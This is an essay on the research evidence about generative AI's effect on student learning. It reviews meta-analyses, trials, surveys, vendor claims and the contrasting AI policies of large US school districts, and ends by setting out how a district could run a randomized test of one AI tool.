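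A school can't count on a benefit, because the results vary so much. Bartoš and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably lie, of −1.52 to 1.91 SD. An average student would fall to about the 6th percentile at the low end and rise to the 97th at the high end. If effects follow a bell curve across that range, about four in ten are negative. The researchers looked for subgroups of studies with consistent benefits and found none. Studies published before and after 2023 didn't differ much either, so the arrival of ChatGPT hasn't obviously changed the results.

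The interval is better evidence about the literature than about what AI would do in a classroom. Hardly anything in education moves scores by one and a half SD in either direction, so a good part of the spread must come from tiny samples, odd tests and errors. Bartoš and colleagues consider it plausible that AI helps students learn, and conclude only that the existing studies can't support recommendations.

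Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the RoBMA correction shrinks real effects twice, first by assuming in advance that effects are probably modest, and again by averaging in models where the effect is exactly zero. If so, 0.196 may be too low. But RoBMA doesn't eliminate every effect. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, applied it and several other corrections to pupils' learning losses during school closures. A loss of about 0.12 SD remained, or roughly 30% of a school year.

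### A maths average that has held up so far

The best case for a large benefit comes from *LLAMA LIMA*, a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in maths, updated every two months. In January 2026, Strohmaier and colleagues reported an average of 0.31 SD from 15 studies. The average was 0.57 by September and 0.52 in the November version (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), which covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and gives a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.72.

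The average effect rose between January and September as the number of studies more than doubled. By a rough calculation that counts each study equally, the added studies must have averaged nearly 0.8 SD to raise it that far. An average that changes this much when studies are added is not yet stable. The rise might also mean that AI tools have improved. The estimate is 0.42 for tools from 2022 and 0.74 for those from 2025, but the ranges overlap heavily and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

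Strohmaier and colleagues take more care than most. They include only studies with a control group that doesn't use AI. If a paper has implausible data or references that don't exist, all four researchers review it, write to its authors if doubts remain, and leave it out if they get no reply. In November they dropped one study because they had misread what its control group did, and another because it reused a different team's data without acknowledgment. In an ordinary meta-analysis, both would have stayed in the average permanently.

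They also checked for publication bias with RoBMA and found weak evidence against it. The data were about 2.8 times as likely without bias as with it, so someone who started at even odds would still put the chance of bias at 27%. The adjusted average is 0.50, almost unchanged, but its 95% range now runs from 0.00 to 0.72. The method gives only a 4% probability of no effect, but that is enough to put the lower end at exactly zero, because a 95% range cuts off only the lowest 2.5%.

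This check may miss some bias because *LLAMA LIMA* excludes theses, dissertations and reports that don't go through peer review, where disappointing results are most likely to end up. Boolzen and colleagues looked more broadly at generative AI across science, technology and maths and found an effect of only 0.076 SD after correcting for bias, which is another reason for caution. Only four of their studies were about maths, however, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

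The breakdown by type of study is more useful to a school than the average:

| | Studies | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI added to a teacher's lessons | 27 | 0.68 |
| AI used with no teacher in either group | 8 | 0.21 |
| AI in place of a teacher | 4 | 0.09 |
| Students assigned individually at random | 12 | 0.35 |
| Whole groups assigned at random | 8 | 0.70 |
| No random assignment | 17 | 0.54 |

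The first three rows suggest that AI works best alongside a teacher, which Gu and Yan also found. The effect was much smaller when students used AI without a teacher. The twelve trials that assigned individual students, usually the most reliable design, gave one of the lower estimates, but the evidence that design matters here is very weak. These comparisons are also between studies that may differ in many other ways.

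One of the estimates fits badly with the American evidence. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.39 SD after one hour of use, plus 0.14 SD for every doubling of that time, or about 0.8 SD after nine hours. The Tennessee students who practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained less than a tenth as much, about 0.06 SD a year, which corresponds to about nine hours of practice at the hourly rate of gain found in that trial.

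Part of the gap is probably legitimate. The Tennessee trial used a broad test of the year's maths, while short studies often test only the topic just taught, where gains are easier to produce. In addition, most of the Tennessee comparison schools used other maths software. These two differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, and a district planning a year-long programme should give much more weight to the Tennessee figure.

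### Selecting a few studies or averaging many

The *Systematic Review* page of SCALE's Repository lists 135 research syntheses, including the September version of *LLAMA LIMA*. But SCALE bases its key findings on individual studies and doesn't average their results.

That suits a school leader considering a particular product, because they can find out what the tool did, who used it and what the comparison group did. It's a poor way to find small effects. None of the four small trials that Walker and colleagues cite as finding no immediate benefit could reliably detect an effect below 0.50 SD. A pooled analysis of their 376 participants could detect an effect of about 0.29 SD. A reader who counts the trials with and without significant gains would count all four as evidence against AI, even if each had found a small benefit.

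Pooling studies helps only when they test roughly the same thing and aren't all wrong in the same direction. Averaging cancels out chance errors, which go both ways, but it preserves any error the studies share. Selecting studies by quality removes some shared errors, such as those from comparing groups that differed from the start. It does little about publication bias, because Fesler and colleagues could select only from the studies that researchers had chosen to release.

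Weak methods are common in meta-analyses across education, not just in those on AI. *Exploring the methodological quality of education intervention meta-analyses* (Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 247 meta-analyses of school programmes and found that few had registered a plan in advance or shared their data. Most didn't use the statistical methods that experts agree on.

Researchers can also do both, selecting studies strictly and then averaging their results. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) did this for older tutoring software in American schools, starting with 2,218 records and keeping 18 experiments. O'Neill is now doing something similar with 44 well-designed experiments on AI, and Barshay describes the results so far as "far less sanguine" than those of the published meta-analyses. There are often too few studies to calculate the narrower averages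 that Tipton recommends. For example, a meta-analysis of AI tutors for maths practice in American middle schools would have two randomized trials to combine, both from the same district.

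## What schools decide while the evidence is missing

Schools can't wait for a third randomized trial before deciding what to do about AI, because most of their students already use it. In *More Students Use AI for Homework*, Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) found that 62% of American students from middle school to college said they used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May. Their survey for RAND had 1,214 respondents, MeriTalk reports, and middle and high school students accounted for most of the rise.

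Other surveys give different figures for schoolchildren. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports that 54% of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed by Pew Research used chatbots for schoolwork, including 10% who used them for most or all of it. *AI is in nearly every classroom* puts the share of high school students at up to 84% by mid-2025. The surveys cover different ages and ask about different tools, so they can't be combined into a trend. In 2023, 13% of teenagers used ChatGPT for school, but that figure left out other chatbots, so part of the rise to 54% comes from the change in the question.

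Teachers are adopting AI about as quickly. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of teachers using AI to plan lessons rose from about a quarter in 2023–24 to more than half in 2024–25.

### Which results will outlast the models

Many of the 52 studies that Walker and colleagues count tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Teachers in the Turkish trial of an assistant for teachers, for example, used GPT-4o in spring 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and the draft paper came out in June 2026. Products also change during a trial. Halfway through the second year of the Tennessee study, Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo opened.

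Results that depend on what a model can do go out of date fastest. The plain chatbot in the Turkish maths trial got only half the practice problems right, but a school can learn almost nothing from that about the error rate of a chatbot it might buy now. The 30-second wait that frustrated tutors in the first pilot of Tutor CoPilot is an equally poor guide to how quickly current tools respond.

Results that depend mainly on how students behave should hold up longer as models improve. Students often ask AI for the answer when they can get it, and a better model gives them more reason to. Struggling students seldom use a tutor when it is optional, and students are poor judges of how much they have learned with AI. Although these patterns may not hold, a district could reasonably plan around them, but not around an effect size from 2023.

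To get round this problem, Barnard and colleagues suggest asking whether a tool gives students more of the experiences that research already supports, such as personalised instruction, complex problem-solving, discussion and lasting relationships with teachers. Evidence about those experiences still applies when a company updates its model. But it is hard to tell whether a tool provides them. GPT Tutor's hints sound like personalised instruction, for example, but they didn't raise exam scores. The framework can help a school choose which tools to try, but the school still has to find out whether they work.

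### What slows American trials

Researchers often need parents' permission to study children, and the families who give it may differ from those who don't. In the Arkansas study of LitLab, families had opted in. If researchers randomly assign students after their parents have agreed, this difference doesn't bias the comparison, but the results then apply only to the kind of family that agrees.

A trial also needs some students to go without the tool, which is getting harder to arrange. Google opened Gemini to K-12 students of all ages in August 2026. Administrators can switch it off, but Education Week (2026) reported that a high school principal in Ohio learned of the change from a news story. A district that leaves Gemini on loses its comparison group, even if nobody there decided to adopt the tool.

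Researchers also need data agreements with both vendors, which hold the records of what students did, and school systems, which hold the test scores. A law on AI in schools may do little to help. Florida's new rules, described below, require tools to keep records of student interactions for at least 30 days, which is much shorter than a semester. Districts must report how often and for how long students use each tool, but they don't have to report figures for individual students, so nobody could link those reports to learning.

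Large trials are expensive, and their main American funder, the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), has been shrinking. IES used to spend nearly $800 million a year, according to Tyler and Drew's *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs*. In February 2025, the federal government cancelled roughly $1 billion in research funding, and IES stopped nearly all its data collections and evaluations, Brookings reports.

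GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a report by Congress's audit office, describes the institute's condition as of 1 December 2026:

- The Education Department eliminated 170 of its 192 staff in 2025 and ended 108 contracts, without consulting the institute's acting director about the contracts.
- The institute has since hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom it had laid off, and advertised at least 12 more jobs.
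- It has no strategic vision and no plan for the staff it needs.

The future of the What Works Clearinghouse, which the institute runs, is just as unclear. In February, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) received recommendations to narrow the clearinghouse's work to practice guides and tools. A practice guide tells teachers what research supports in, say, teaching fractions. Such advice stays useful for a long time, but it wouldn't tell a district whether a particular AI tutor works. AERA's *Reimagining IES Report Offers Recommendations for "Relevance and Renewal"* notes that nobody knew what steps, if any, would follow. In April, the administration proposed further cuts to education research in its 2027 budget. Morgan (2026), in *Trump's Proposed FY27 Budget Cuts Threaten the Future of Education Research*, says the proposal contradicts those recommendations.

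Restoring the money might not change what schools do. Tyler and Drew say that in early 2025 a society of education researchers, hoping to defend the institute, asked selected members for examples of federally funded studies that had made a real difference to schools, and there were hardly any to offer. Their scepticism is a useful corrective, but it's partly about how schools use research, and schools can't use trials that haven't been run.

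### What vendors can show

With so few independent trials, districts depend heavily on what companies tell them. EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, looked at the public claims of ten providers: four of the largest publishers, three mid-sized curriculum companies and three digital-first firms. Apfel reports in *Study* that only one of the ten offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved educational outcomes.

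Several of the others cited research on the product from before the company added AI, which can't establish whether the AI helps. For example, a reading programme might have a good trial from 2019 and now generate new passages on demand. Even if the passages are well written, they may not follow the order in which the programme teaches its skills, and that order may be why it worked in 2019.

EdReports relied on public information and didn't test any product, so its finding covers only what companies have published. Some of the nine may have unpublished studies, and some of their features may work well. EdReports also kept the companies anonymous, so a district can't tell which one had the evidence. Sara Kloek, of a trade association for software companies, told Apfel that for some vendors the research "just may not be there yet".

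Schools may not know that they have AI to evaluate. Matt Moyer, an elementary school principal in Pennsylvania, told Apfel that some tools his school already used had built-in AI that nobody had mentioned. A district that vetted a product two years ago may have approved something quite different from what its pupils now use. Lora Kaiser, who runs a non-profit that studies the education market, wants vendors to let schools choose whether to accept each new AI feature. That would also help researchers, because they can test a feature if schools can switch it on for only some classes.

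### What three large districts decided

The three largest US school districts have made very different choices, and none appears to have based its choice on a study of learning.

| | New York City | Los Angeles | Miami-Dade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main decision | No student-facing generative AI up to grade 8 | No generative AI for students on district devices | Google's Gemini for high school students |
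| Students affected | Nearly 600,000 | About 378,000 | More than 105,000 |
| Period | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year | Since spring 2025 |
| Main exceptions | Assistive technology, high school pilots, career courses | Personal devices not covered | Parents must opt in under a state rule due by July 2027 |

#### New York City

On 2 September, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on AI from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, to grade 8. In high schools, up to 50,000 general education students may join one of five pilots, with at most five classes in each school. One pilot uses Quill for 15 minutes of close reading practice a week, and another uses Edia for 20 minutes of maths coaching a week. All high school students must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes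 wrong. The city bans companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, in every grade.

Teachers in New York City Public Schools may still use AI to plan lessons, but according to the district's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, they may not use it for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions such as whether a student moves up a grade. Students keep any technology that their special education plans require.

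The policy page says AI "can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning". This is plausible, but neither the page nor the press release cites a study of AI's effect on learning to support the moratorium. The press release describes a planned product review that includes evidence of "instructional impact", but according to the policy page, the existing review covers data privacy and security, and the city still has to build the capacity to judge whether a tool helps students learn.

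#### Los Angeles

Los Angeles went further. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that district staff revealed on the same day that filtering software now blocked all generative AI on students' laptops and tablets, which surprised even school board members. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use. The block doesn't affect a student's own phone or computer unless the student signs in with a district account.

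The district's chief academic officer told Dale that AI was "an emerging technology", and a spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction would stay in place while the district reviewed instructional use and safeguards. Neither explanation refers to research on learning. A committee is due to recommend a longer-term policy by the end of the school year.

Both cities faced a similar decision in the winter of 2022–23. They blocked ChatGPT, and within a year both were moving towards letting students use it, according to Tech Policy Press.

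#### Miami-Dade

Miami-Dade also blocked chatbots in 2023, then spent months comparing nearly a dozen of them. WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025) describes how staff assessed accuracy, privacy and fairness, and tested the chatbots' responses to the rudest questions they could think of. The district chose Gemini, partly because Google promised not to train its models on what students typed. Staff carefully checked whether the chatbot was safe to give to students, but they didn't test whether students would learn more with it.

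Valle (2025) wrote *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education* for Google. It says Gemini "functions like a personal tutor" but gives no figures on learning. With more than 105,000 users, the district could have produced some of the best evidence in the country by giving half its high schools Gemini a year before the rest.

New state rules will change the programme. Florida's education board adopted them on 16 September, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). The Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy* requires every district to have a policy by July 2027 that lets parents decide whether their child uses an AI tool directly, and offers a comparable tool without AI to children whose parents don't opt in. Districts must also review whether tools improve outcomes, and vendors must disclose any independent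 studies. But a lack of studies "may not, by itself, preclude approval", so districts can still approve tools that have not been independently studied.

#### Smaller districts

Chicago dropped a plan to give high school students Gemini this school year but kept an AI-assisted literacy tool for younger pupils, according to Eng's *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (2026). The Frederick County school board voted 6–1 in October to restrict AI in every grade, a few weeks after introducing Gemini, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026). States offer limited help. Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault conclude in *Leading Through Uncertainty* (2026) that most states still lack a coherent strategy and an evidence base for AI in schools.

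### Restrict, adopt or test

Behind these decisions are three views of what to do when nobody knows whether a tool helps.

**Some want schools to restrict AI until someone shows a benefit.** Mayor Mamdani takes this view for younger children, and so does Schools Beyond Screens, the group of parents and teachers that campaigned for limits in Los Angeles. In New York's announcement, State Senator Andrew Gounardes complained of "big promises of benefits but little evidence to back them up". A school can decline to use a product without proving that it is harmful, and the lower exam scores in the Turkish maths trial are a specific reason for caution.

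Still, a lack of evidence that AI tools help children doesn't show that the tools harm them, so supporters of the restrictions have to believe that letting in a bad tool hurts children more than keeping out a good one. That's reasonable for five-year-olds, whom researchers have hardly studied, and for tools whose best measured gains are small. It's harder to defend for middle school maths, where one of the two randomized trials in Tennessee found a small gain and neither found a significant loss. The Turkish students who did worse were in grades 9 to 11, where New York City allows some use, though of more restricted tools. The city based its limits on children's development, and the trials so far neither support nor contradict those limits.

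A complete ban also stops a district from producing the evidence it says it is waiting for. New York's advisory coalition will report in April 2027 without any results from the city's own younger pupils using AI.

**One argument for adopting AI is that students will use it anyway.** "We have an obligation to help them navigate that usage," Jorge Bulnes, a Miami high school principal, told the *New York Times* in the article that WLRN republished. Bans are also hard to enforce. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) explains that software companies are building AI into so many ordinary programs that districts find it very difficult to keep out. If students will use a chatbot whatever the school does, the useful comparison is between a supervised chatbot and an unsupervised one. In Turkey, the version with teachers' hints avoided the loss that the plain version caused.

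This argument is better than it first looks, but it holds only if the school's chatbot replaces the one students use at home. When a Miami official asked Gemini for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, it offered to help with the structure instead. A student who wants the whole essay can open another chatbot in seconds. None of the trials described so far tested whether giving students a school chatbot reduces their use of others, and if it doesn't, the school has only added a second chatbot. High usage doesn't show that a chatbot helps students learn, since they also use plenty of things that don't. Schools can also teach students about AI without giving them a chatbot for their schoolwork, as New York's two compulsory lessons show.

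Students' worries are weak evidence about whether AI harms critical thinking. In RAND's survey, the share of middle schoolers with this concern rose from 48% to 68% during 2025, but Heather Schwartz, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2026) that students' belief doesn't prove the harm is real.

Accelerate favors **adopting AI in limited trials and measuring its effects**, and has paid for comparison studies of products already in schools. The lack of evidence supports this position most directly, because uncertainty is a reason to find out, and nobody has to guess first whether AI helps or harms. But many pilots try a tool in a few classrooms without measuring its effect.

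Results from New York's high school pilots could overstate a tool's benefit or miss it. Schools apply to join and officials judge each application on its merits, so participating classes will probably have more enthusiastic teachers than other classes. The city has promised only a "limited evaluation plan". If Edia raised scores as much per hour as Khan Academy did in Tennessee, 20 minutes a week from September to April would add about 0.06 SD. The city would need about 9,000 students to detect that reliably, even if it assigned them individually, so a small evaluation would very likely detect no effect.

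New York is one of the few districts big enough to get better evidence from its pilots. If more suitable classes apply than the cap allows, the city could choose among them by lottery and compare the classes that get in with those that don't. This would add very little to the cost of the pilots.

### How a district could test one use

Walker and colleagues advise education leaders to evaluate a specific use of AI. For example, a hypothetical district with 15 ninth-grade English teachers, each with four classes of 25, might be considering a tool that drafts comments on essays for teachers to edit. Students never interact with the tool, so New York's moratorium wouldn't cover it and Florida's opt-in rule probably wouldn't either.

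1. In September, all 1,500 students write a short essay in class without AI.
2. The district draws lots to pick two of each teacher's four classes. The teacher uses the tool for those two and comments on the others' essays as usual.
3. Over the semester, each class writes three essays. Teachers note how long they spend on each set.
4. Someone who doesn't know which classes had the tool reads a sample of the comments and counts those that tell a student what to change.
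5. In January, all students write another essay in class without AI. Teachers from other schools mark it, also without knowing who had the tool.
6. The district compares all the classes as it originally assigned them, including any in which the teacher gave up on the tool.

Every teacher has some classes that use the tool and some that don't, so differences in teaching skill can't be mistaken for an effect of the tool. But teachers may use ideas from the tool in their other classes, which would make it look less useful than it is. The district could instead have each teacher use the tool in all of their classes or in none, but with only 15 teachers the results would be much less precise.

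Suppose the results come out like this:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Useful comments per essay | 4 | 7 |
| Teacher's time per class set | 150 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Unassisted essay in January | – | 0.02 SD higher (plausible range −0.09 to 0.13) |

The tool has saved teachers time and given students more feedback. It probably hasn't changed how well they write on their own. The data rule out a large effect in either direction, assuming that 5% of the variation in marks lies between classes and that the September essay explains half of it. It would therefore be wrong to tell parents that the tool improves writing. The district now has to decide whether saving 40 minutes per set of essays is worth the price of the licence.

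A district that had marked the students' revised homework instead might have told them that, because a similar tool in Michigan improved revised essays but not quiz scores.

In September, before anyone grows attached to the tool, the district should decide what it will do about each possible result. It should also ask the vendor to report any change to the model during the semester. If the vendor replaces the model in the spring, the district can repeat the January essay a year later with a new draw, using the same teachers, marking scheme and forms.
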